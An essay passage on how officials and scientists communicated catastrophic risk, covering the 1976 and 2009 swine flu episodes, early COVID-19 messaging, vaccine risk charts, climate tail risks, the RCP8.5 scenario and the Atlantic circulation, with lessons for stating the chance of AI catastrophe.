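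Mathews took "unknown" as a reason to act, although it sounds more cautious than a number. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had to mean more than zero, and that no politician could explain to voters afterwards that the chance had seemed too low to bother with. The same reasoning would apply to a 2% chance, so giving him a number might not have changed his decision.

It might have made him ask what the number referred to. A pandemic could spread without being as deadly as the one in 1918, and some members may have had the same figure in mind for each question. Someone who gave a 2% chance of spread, and a 2% chance of 1918-like severity if it did spread, would put the chance of a repeat of 1918 at:

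0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

If each probability is 20%, the chance of both is 1 in 25. Sencer's memo gave the 1918 death toll near the top and never estimated severity separately.

One committee member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu faster than that. Sencer therefore asked for one decision, within two weeks, on both making the vaccine and giving it to everyone, although only the decision to make it had such a tight deadline.

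President Ford announced the programme that month. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended vaccination on 16 December because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and occasionally kill. Researchers later put the extra risk of the syndrome at roughly 1 in 100,000.

That outcome doesn't prove the decision wrong, since even a 10% chance of a deadly pandemic would justify making a great deal of vaccine. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg object mainly to the way Sencer tied making the vaccine to vaccinating the public. He could have made mass vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a stated size. Some state officials said they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak. That was easy to claim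 afterwards, and the flu might have spread too quickly for a two-month response.

Another committee member, Reuel Stallones, reasoned that public health would suffer avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme. This ignores any harm from the programme itself. Some arguments for drastic action on AI are weaker because they likewise ignore the harm the action could cause.

Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the risk. They thought doing so would be unscientific and would mislead laypeople, although some of the scientists involved did estimate the probabilities for a colleague's academic paper. Neustadt and Fineberg think numbers would have helped because, if one adviser says 2% and another says 20%, somebody will ask why. If advisers won't give numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking them Alexander's question, which is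 what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be.

### 2009: a worst case without a best guess

A different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009. On 16 July, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, told journalists that the health service was planning for as many as 65,000 deaths in Britain. About 30 people had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. By the following March the total was 457, according to the official review, Hine's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010). The planning figure was 142 times that total, but Donaldson had said it was not a forecast.

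The figure of 65,000 deaths was a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible scenario for planners to prepare for. Donaldson took care to explain this and some journalists reported it properly, but many headlines were alarmist, and people got the impression that the government was predicting that many deaths. Hine partly blames the term, because "reasonable" makes the scenario sound fairly likely.

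Planners build such a scenario by choosing a high value for each quantity and multiplying. An earlier kind of flu scenario, in a planning paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assumed that up to 50% of people would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those would die. In a population of 60 million, that gives:

60,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths

The paper concedes that such high rates of illness and death are "relatively unlikely" to occur together. If each had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 100. Adding a third independent assumption with the same odds would lower it to 1 in 1,000. A planner could therefore combine individually reasonable assumptions into a scenario that almost certainly won't happen.

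The government gave the public a worst case of 65,000 deaths but no best estimate. At first nobody could have made a good one, because many infected people had few or no symptoms, so the number of cases and the share that were fatal were unknown. After the first wave, modellers forecast the second very accurately, but officials never used those forecasts in public. People could therefore compare the worst case only with the mostly mild illness around them, and Hine thought the difference between the two could have damaged trust in the government.

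Hine recommended publishing best estimates regularly, so that no single figure would be big news. UK Parliament's *Scientific evidence report published* (2011) describes a similar request from a committee of MPs for the most probable scenarios. Keeping the worst case secret would have been a poor alternative, because hospitals needed the figure and it would probably have leaked after being sent to so many planners.

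The worst case influenced spending as well as headlines. Ministers decided to buy enough vaccine for the whole population, ordering 90 million doses from one manufacturer and eventually taking just under 35 million. Hine defends the purchase as insurance against a virus that could have turned severe, but warns that officials who lack information tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. She wanted ministers to choose consciously between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely one.

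An AI planning scenario could easily mislead in the same way. If a government told hospitals to prepare for an AI-assisted attack that killed 100,000 people, newspapers would probably report 100,000 expected deaths unless officials also said how likely such an attack was.

### 2020: a low risk, for now

Whitty said in *CMO for England statement on the Wuhan novel coronavirus* on 24 January 2020 that the risk to the British public "remains low", but that the country might well see some cases. Three days later the health secretary, Matt Hancock, also told Parliament that the risk was low, according to the Health Foundation's *Matt Hancock tells parliament that risk to the UK public* (2020). The American CDC called the immediate risk to the general public low too, but described the virus as a very serious threat to public health.

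On 30 January 2020 Britain's four chief medical officers raised the risk level to "moderate". In their *Statement from the 4 UK Chief Medical Officers on novel coronavirus* they said they didn't think the risk to individuals had changed, but that governments should plan for a wider outbreak. Two weeks later a notice from Public Health England, reproduced in the University of Wolverhampton's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), rated the risk to the public as moderate and to individuals as low. Students might have found these ratings contradictory, since the public is made up of individuals.

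Both descriptions could be true because "low" described a person's chance of catching the virus at the time, when Britain had hardly any cases, and "moderate" described what might happen to the country. An MP had noticed the same difficulty in the 2009 pandemic, observing in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011) that scientists look at whole populations, while people want to know about the danger to themselves and their families. But a person's own danger over the following year depended almost entirely on whether an epidemic occurred.

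By 5 May 2023 COVID-19 had killed more than 208,000 people in Britain, according to the BBC, or about 1 in 320. Suppose that in January 2020 someone had thought there was only a 10% chance of an epidemic that bad. The average resident's chance of dying in it would then have been:

0.1 × 1/320 = 1/3,200

This is far higher than the chance of catching the virus in the last week of January, which for most people was probably less than one in a million. The gap can close quickly, because 100 infections that double every four days become about 1.6 million in eight weeks.

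Officials had much larger numbers in mind. Churchill (2021) said in a parliamentary answer, *Coronavirus*, that the reasonable worst case for pandemic flu had partly informed planning at the start of 2020. Hancock told MPs that early planning had used a worst case of 820,000 deaths (PoliticsHome, *Matt Hancock Was Warned Of 'Reasonable Worst-Case Scenario' Of 820,000 UK Deaths*). The flu paper's percentages give roughly that total for Britain's population in 2020. A newspaper report, *Chief scientist told Dominic Cummings Covid will 'sweep the world'*, describes evidence that in early February officials kept the true scale of the threat from the public and the prime minister.

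In early 2020 the public mostly heard about the present risk and not the future one, whereas in 2009 it had heard the worst case without the likely one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* criticises a "lack of urgency" in the initial response, and calls the four governments' actions "too little, too late". The word "low" does not by itself explain this, because ministers had much more information than that. But it gave people who heard it little reason to prepare or to press ministers to hurry.

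A clearer statement would have given both risks, with dates: "You are very unlikely to catch this virus this week. There is a serious chance of a large epidemic by the summer, and if it comes, many people will be in danger." Assurances about today's AI models don't cover the models that companies plan to build, so they also need to give both the present and the later risk, with dates.

### 2021: the risk beside the benefit

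In spring 2021 doctors linked the AstraZeneca vaccine to a rare kind of blood clot. Britain's medicines regulator counted 79 cases and 19 deaths after about 20 million doses, or roughly 4 cases per million doses. On 7 April officials announced that healthy people under 30 should be offered a different vaccine, and showed the public charts from the Winton Centre at Cambridge. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* came from the same group.

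The charts compared serious clots caused by the vaccine with intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks, for each age group and at three levels of exposure to the virus. These are some of the figures per 100,000 people:

| Age | Exposure | Admissions prevented | Serious clots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | Low | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 20–29 | High | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 60–69 | Low | 14.1 | 0.2 |

People could see why the advice differed by age, and why it might change for young adults if infections rose. Both columns counted serious illness in the same group of people, which avoided the problem of comparing unrelated risks. But the charts left out some benefits, including protection against long-term illness.

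The United States handled a similar problem differently. On 13 April federal agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for everyone, after six cases of clotting in about 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later, after government scientists compared the vaccine's benefits and risks by age and sex. Americans therefore heard about the danger well before they heard how it compared with the benefits.

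Confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell. A poll by the health research group KFF soon afterwards found that fewer than half of Americans were confident it was safe, compared with more than two-thirds for each of its two rivals. In Britain, official surveys found little change in willingness to be vaccinated that spring. This doesn't show that the charts worked better than a pause, because AstraZeneca's vaccine was central to the British programme and many people had already had it without trouble, while Johnson & Johnson's made up less than 5% of American doses. American vaccination rates also began to fall in mid-April, though by then most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had been.

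Experiments give better evidence on openness. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it reduced trust. In a British experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, people who first heard a confident claim about a vaccine reacted worse to later contradictory evidence than people who were told about the uncertainty from the start. Officials who want high uptake quickly may therefore have a reason to hide bad news, but doing so risks losing public trust they will need later.

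### Whether the public panics

Officials worried about alarming people even with little evidence that people would overreact. The scientists who first discussed the Fort Dix results in 1976 agreed to keep them quiet, partly to avoid raising public concern. The CDC abandoned this plan within days because it feared a leak. The expert committee also liked the idea of vaccinating in summer because the risk of panic would be lowest then.

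During the 2009 pandemic, British headlines warned of 65,000 possible deaths, but Hine calls the public's response "calm and collaborative". That judgment is based on interviews, many of them with people who ran the response, and on the government's own opinion tracking, so it isn't a rigorous test. Hine does mention long queues of anxious people seeking vaccination in parts of the United States, but queueing for a vaccine during a pandemic seems reasonable.

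Disaster sociologists have found for decades that panic is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, concluded that people in fires, floods and explosions seldom flee wildly or abandon one another. More often they help strangers, or lose time because they don't believe the warning. Most of this research concerns sudden physical dangers that people can see, so it is weaker evidence about an invisible threat that may be years away.

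The supermarket shortages in Britain in March 2020 came mostly from people adding a few items and shopping more often. The market research company Kantar found that only a small minority of shoppers had bought extraordinary amounts. The shelves could have emptied even if most shoppers were acting sensibly, so the shortages are not clear evidence of panic.

The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess use the term "elite panic" for overreaction by people in charge, including their exaggerated fear that the public will panic. In 1976, officials went from odds that most members privately put at 20% or less to the certainty of a million deaths. That is closer to panic than anything Hine records among the public in 2009. Fear of blame seems to have driven the officials more than terror did. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

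Fear of public panic is therefore a weak reason for withholding an estimate of AI risk. Fear of blame could distort decisions about AI too, toward either too much caution or too little. A minister might expect more blame for a catastrophe than for an unnecessary ban, or more for losing an industry than for failing to act on a danger that most voters never saw.

### What AI lacks

Pandemic forecasters can count past cases. There were three flu pandemics between 1900 and 1975, or about 4% a year, which is within the range that most of the 1976 experts privately gave. But past cases can also mislead. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who attended the committee's March meeting, had noticed large epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 and warned in the *New York Times* that they came every eleven years. On the usual list, the next pandemic after 1968 came 41 years later, in 2009. AI forecasters have no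 series of past catastrophes to count or misread.

During a pandemic, new evidence also corrects bad estimates quickly. British officials issued new planning assumptions three times between July and October 2009, and anyone who called the risk from COVID-19 low in January 2020 could see by March that they had been wrong. Estimates of AI risk get no such correction, so it is more important to agree beforehand, as Alexander wanted, on which events should change the plan.

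Governments could separate preparation from drastic action, as Neustadt and Fineberg wished Sencer had done. They could pass the laws needed to halt dangerous AI development and use them only if a specified warning sign appeared. But by the time the sign appears, it may be too late, which is the objection Sencer's staff raised about air travel. Experts can estimate how long a flu virus takes to cross a country and how long a vaccine takes to work, but nobody knows how much warning AI would give. People who expect very little have a serious argument for acting before the sign appears.

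People could also act on pandemic advice themselves. In 2009 British posters told them to catch their sneezes in a tissue and bin it, and in 2021 a 25-year-old could use a chart to choose a vaccine. A chart like the Winton Centre's for AI would instead have to compare options for governments, such as allowing or delaying the next generation of AI models, and show the dangers of each side by side. Without measured figures, the designers could fill in the chart separately for an optimist and a pessimist. Readers could then see which assumptions change the answer, as the level of exposure did for people in their twenties.

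## The record from climate change

For more than thirty years, climate scientists have had to decide how much to tell governments about disasters that are unlikely but hard to rule out. They can measure the warming so far, but nobody has lived through the most extreme outcomes, which could take centuries to arrive. Pandemic planners, by contrast, could count past pandemics.

### The weight of the tail

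In 2007 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimated how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2 to 4.5°C. It added that values well above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded", but a busy minister would probably have remembered only the best estimate.

The economist Martin Weitzman thought the part that the minister forgot could matter more. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, drew two probability curves that roughly fit the IPCC's figures. They agree up to 4.5°C and differ only in how quickly the probability falls after that:

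| Eventual warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

On the fat-tailed curve, doubling the warming cuts the probability only about eightfold. Weitzman called any such curve "little more than conjectural speculation", because past data provide a lot of information about the middle of the range but very little about the extremes. Two experts could therefore agree on all the observations and still differ 20,000-fold on the probability of 10°C of warming. Similarly, AI forecasters could agree about what today's systems can do and still differ widely on the probability of catastrophe.

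The expected harm also depends on how bad 10°C would be. A leading economic model implied a loss of 19% of world output, though its designer never meant it for such high temperatures. Weitzman thought that much warming would threaten civilisation. To see how much this matters, suppose that 3°C costs 2% of output, and that each halving of income hurts twice as much as the one before, a common assumption in economics. The harm is then:

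harm = 1 ÷ (share of output left) − 1

A 2% loss of output gives a harm of about 0.02. If 10°C of warming left only 1% of output, the harm would be 99. A 1.4% chance of that outcome would add 1.39 to the expected harm, 68 times the harm from the 2% loss.

| Output left at 10°C | Thin tail, compared with a 2% loss | Fat tail, compared with a 2% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.000008 times | 0.16 times |
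| 10% | 0.0003 times | 6 times |
| 1% | 0.003 times | 68 times |

In these examples the tail dominates only if it is fat and the damage is extreme. Weitzman also showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected harm is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Other economists reply that there must be a limit to what people would give up to avoid a disaster, and that the expected harm is finite once a model includes one. That seems right, but someone still has to choose the limit, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

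Weitzman concluded that cutting emissions is a kind of insurance. On the fat-tailed curve, holding greenhouse gases at 500 parts per million instead of 700 lowers the median warming from 4°C to 2.5°C, but it cuts the chance of 10°C by about three-quarters, from 3.2% to 0.83%. Advocates of AI regulation could make the same argument without claiming that catastrophe is likely. The comparison with insurance may not persuade everyone, since many people who live on flood plains don't buy flood insurance.

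### Storylines

In its Sixth Assessment Report, which began to appear in 2021, the IPCC gave more space to "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. It described some of them without probabilities, through storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how an extreme event could unfold. For example, it projected that sea level would probably rise by 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions, but it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because the collapse of ice sheets is poorly understood.

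An engineer designing a flood barrier can use the 2-metre figure to test whether the design would fail. The figure is of little use to a newspaper reader, because "cannot be ruled out" could mean a probability of 10% or 0.1%. Storylines about AI would have the same weakness, and they would also be harder to check. Climate scientists can test whether a storyline obeys the laws of physics, but there is no comparable test for a story about an AI system escaping human control.

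Some researchers thought the IPCC still paid too little attention to the worst outcomes. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and called for a research programme to find out. Kemp said in a University of Cambridge press release, *Climate change* (2022), that ignoring worst cases was "naive risk-management at best and fatally foolish at worst".

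Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks, and that climate research already relied too much on implausibly high emissions. Kemp's group answered that the risks were plausible and neglected. Both sides have a point. Hundreds of studies of crops or heatwaves under extreme emissions don't examine whether famine and war could bring down governments. But asking for research on extinction puts the word in headlines before anyone has estimated how likely extinction is, and the press release's own headline mentioned the "potential to end humanity".

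### A worst case called "business as usual"

The extreme emissions that Burgess and colleagues complained about came mostly from RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 as the highest of four pathways for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra energy the planet would be absorbing in 2100, in watts per square metre, not a temperature. The scenario assumed no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts it at roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

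RCP8.5 therefore assumed no climate policy, and it was near the top of the range even among no-policy scenarios. Many researchers called it "business as usual", which conveyed the assumption but not how high the scenario was in that range. Hausfather (2019) pointed out in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that the phrase suggested this was the likely result if society made no concerted effort to cut emissions. Anyone who expected governments to do little could then read the scenario as a forecast.

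The IPCC's temperature ranges made it easier to assume that RCP8.5, its highest-emissions scenario, was likely. In 2013 the IPCC projected warming of 4.3°C by the end of the century under RCP8.5, with a "likely" range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. "Likely" described how the climate would respond to those emissions, not how probable the emissions were.

Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of emissions scenarios, says in *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome". Hausfather and colleagues blame the misreading of RCP8.5 partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. If those scientists could misread the label, ministers were unlikely to understand it.

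In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Scientific American reported their concern that doing so made climate targets look harder to reach than they were. They had not measured this effect on readers. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), and noted that people typically cited warming of 3 to 5°C from past IPCC projections. Other defenders of high scenarios said that these reveal dangers that appear only with a lot of warming, and that thawing soils and other natural sources could add to human emissions. By 2022 the IPCC had largely sided with Hausfather and Peters. In a passage quoted in the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5*, it called high-end scenarios useful for exploring risks but said that people should not present them as "business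 as usual".

The label did more damage when scientists replaced the scenario. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the next generation of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that emissions as high as RCP8.5's had become "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. On 16 May, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had neither written the scenario nor withdrawn it. *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* (Yandell, 2026) reported that in December, after another round of climate talks had failed, Trump said a UN group had "debunked" earlier climate science.

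These attacks were effective partly because the criticism of the label was fair. In a May 2025 order, the White House had already called it misleading to present RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, a view many climate scientists shared.

Treating a worst case as the expected one also exaggerates progress in limiting warming. The new middle scenario, based roughly on current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Comparing that with RCP8.5 suggests the world has avoided 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues think about 0.7°C is a fairer estimate, because the average scenario without climate policy led to about 3.5°C.

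The same could happen to AI estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments don't intervene. If they then intervene, the estimate should fall, but opponents will call the 10% a false alarm unless the forecaster said from the start what would lower it. Avoiding phrases such as "business as usual" and "on the current path" would also help, because they leave readers to guess what the forecaster has assumed.

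Hausfather and colleagues describe the remaining risk of extreme warming more carefully, giving the outcome, date, probability and assumed emissions together. They put the chance of 4°C or more by 2100 at about 2% in the middle scenario. This isn't the overall chance of 4°C, which also depends on how probable each scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to give those probabilities because researchers don't agree on how to work them out.

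### The Atlantic currents

Experts have disagreed in public about the tail risk that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will collapse. This system of ocean currents carries warm water north and cold water south, which keeps northern Europe mild. Warming and melting ice could weaken it, perhaps past a point where it would keep declining whatever people do. In 2021 the IPCC had "medium confidence" that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

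Keating, in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, describes several newer studies that seem to contradict each other:

| Journal and year | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2025 | Near-total loss of the circulation this century | Unlikely |
| *Nature Geoscience*, 2025 | Weakening by 2100, even with very high emissions | 18–43% |
| *Environmental Research Letters*, 2025 | Shutdown after 2100 | 25% of model runs with low emissions, 67% with very high |
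| *JGR Oceans*, 2025 | Start of a collapse, with medium emissions | As early as 2063 |
| *Science Advances*, 2026 | Weakening by 2100, with medium emissions | 51% |

Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "collapse". Some researchers use it for a circulation that has fallen below about 6 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water a second). Others use it for the start of an almost irreversible decline, which could be a century earlier. The oceanographer René van Westen gives the example of a circulation that still carries 12 sverdrups in 2100 but is already collapsing. Depending on the definition, a scientist could truthfully say that collapse had or had not occurred by 2100.

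Journalists then had to fit this into headlines. In April, The Independent's *Atlantic Ocean current collapse now ‘almost inevitable’* (2026) reported a projected slowdown of 42–58% by 2100. From the recent average of about 17 sverdrups, that would leave 7 to 10, still above the usual threshold for a collapsed state. In June, *Shifting currents* (Voosen, 2026) reported new data suggesting that the circulation might withstand warming better than scientists had feared. By August, the BBC Science Focus headline *A ‘monster web’ of ocean currents is set to collapse* was again presenting a disputed risk as a forecast.

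The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf calls this a "whiplash effect", in which the media treat each new study as the final word. But his own estimate has also risen a long way. *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* quotes him as saying that scientists once put the chance of a shutdown at "maybe 5%" and that it now looks like more than 50%. The quotation gives no time frame, so a reader can't tell whether it conflicts with the IPCC's statement about this century. The share of model runs that end in a shutdown isn't a probability either, because the models share flaws and many leave out meltwater from Greenland.

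Reassuring results can also be misread. The oceanographer Jens Terhaar's team found no decline so far in a key Atlantic Ocean current, though Terhaar still expected it to weaken this century. In The Daily Climate's *Scientists debate whether key Atlantic Ocean current is weakening*, Terhaar worried that people would conclude from the finding that climate change wasn't serious.

In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to sort out their disagreements about the Atlantic Ocean circulation. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists their points of agreement and disagreement. They broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken, that about 20 years of direct measurements aren't enough to identify a human cause, and that statistical early-warning signals aren't yet reliable in the real world. They disagreed about whether the circulation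 has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic warming could tip it into collapse. The report doesn't average their opinions into a single probability.

Such lists would also suit an official briefing on AI. Governments can act before experts agree. In 2024, 44 climate scientists signed a letter urging Nordic governments to help prevent a collapse of the Atlantic current system (AMOC), according to JPI Oceans' *AMOC at the crossroads, Arctic Circle Assembly 2025* (2025). Iceland's climate minister said in November 2025 that Iceland had formally classed a possible collapse as a national security concern. Britain had taken a more relaxed view, though it also depends on the current for its mild weather. A minister said in 2024 that the government had not assessed the effects of a collapse but was following the research.

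### Fear and the ability to act

News stories about the Atlantic circulation often mention *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which the currents fail and an ice age arrives within days. Keating found that about 19% of the articles on the circulation in 2024 mentioned the film. Campaigners have long argued about whether this kind of fear helps.

In the best-known research on the question, *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked small groups of people in England about pictures of climate change. Frightening pictures caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but tended to leave them feeling helpless or detached. Pictures of everyday actions, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more able to do something. The research recorded how people felt about the pictures, not what they did afterwards, although communicators often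 cite it as proof that fear backfires.

The results of larger studies are more mixed. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments on frightening messages, mostly about health, and found that the messages changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, with an average effect size of 0.29. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people what they could do. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by about 12%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but by only 2.6%. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it.

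Fear therefore seems good at spreading a message but much less reliable at getting people to do things that take effort. Readers can do little about AI themselves, so it is most useful to tell them what governments could do and whether it would work. The experiment on emotional appeals about AI also suggested this.

### The 100-year flood

Hydrologists call a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year a "100-year flood". The name suggests that such floods arrive once a century, and that a town that has just had one is safe for a long time. If each year is independent, the chance of no such flood in 100 years is:

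0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Over 100 years, the chance of no such flood is about 37%, the chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Margaret Grounds and colleagues (2018) found that describing floods by how often they return encouraged people to think a flood was "due" when there had been none for a while. Giving a percentage chance instead reduced the problem.

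Calling extinction from AI a "1,000-year event" would be even worse than using such a phrase for climate risks, because it would suggest that extinction could happen repeatedly and that nobody alive today needs to worry. "A 0.1% chance each year" avoids both implications, though it still assumes a constant risk.

### A consensus on what?

The most heavily tested number in climate communication is 97%, the approximate share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. Many people guess a much lower figure, and campaigners hope that correcting them will change their beliefs about the climate and, in turn, their support for policy.

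Telling people that scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs or their support for action. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on consensus messages about climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. The messages had an effect size of 0.55 on people's estimates of scientific agreement, but only 0.12 on their own beliefs about the science. At 0.12, a randomly chosen person who had read the message would hold a stronger belief than one who hadn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 10,527 people across 27 countries. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change clearly corrected their estimates of the consensus and slightly raised belief and worry,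 but had no detectable direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

Communicators couldn't honestly use the same message for AI. The nearest equivalent is the 2023 survey finding that 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so most gave a lower figure. The AI Impacts poll also suggested that an expert figure can reduce readers' concern if their own initial estimate was higher.

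The 97% agreement among climate scientists is also about the cause of warming, which they have measured for decades. They do not agree as closely about whether the Atlantic circulation will collapse, which is the better comparison for AI catastrophe. Communicators can still report agreement on narrower points about both risks. For instance, the two groups in Ezra Karger's project largely agreed about how capable AI will become.

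Agreement about AI may come more slowly than it did about warming. In 1995 the IPCC cautiously reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it called human-caused warming "unequivocal". Over those years the planet warmed much as climate models had projected. AI researchers can measure how capable their systems are becoming, but optimists and pessimists both expect capabilities to grow, so that trend alone can't show which group is right about the danger.
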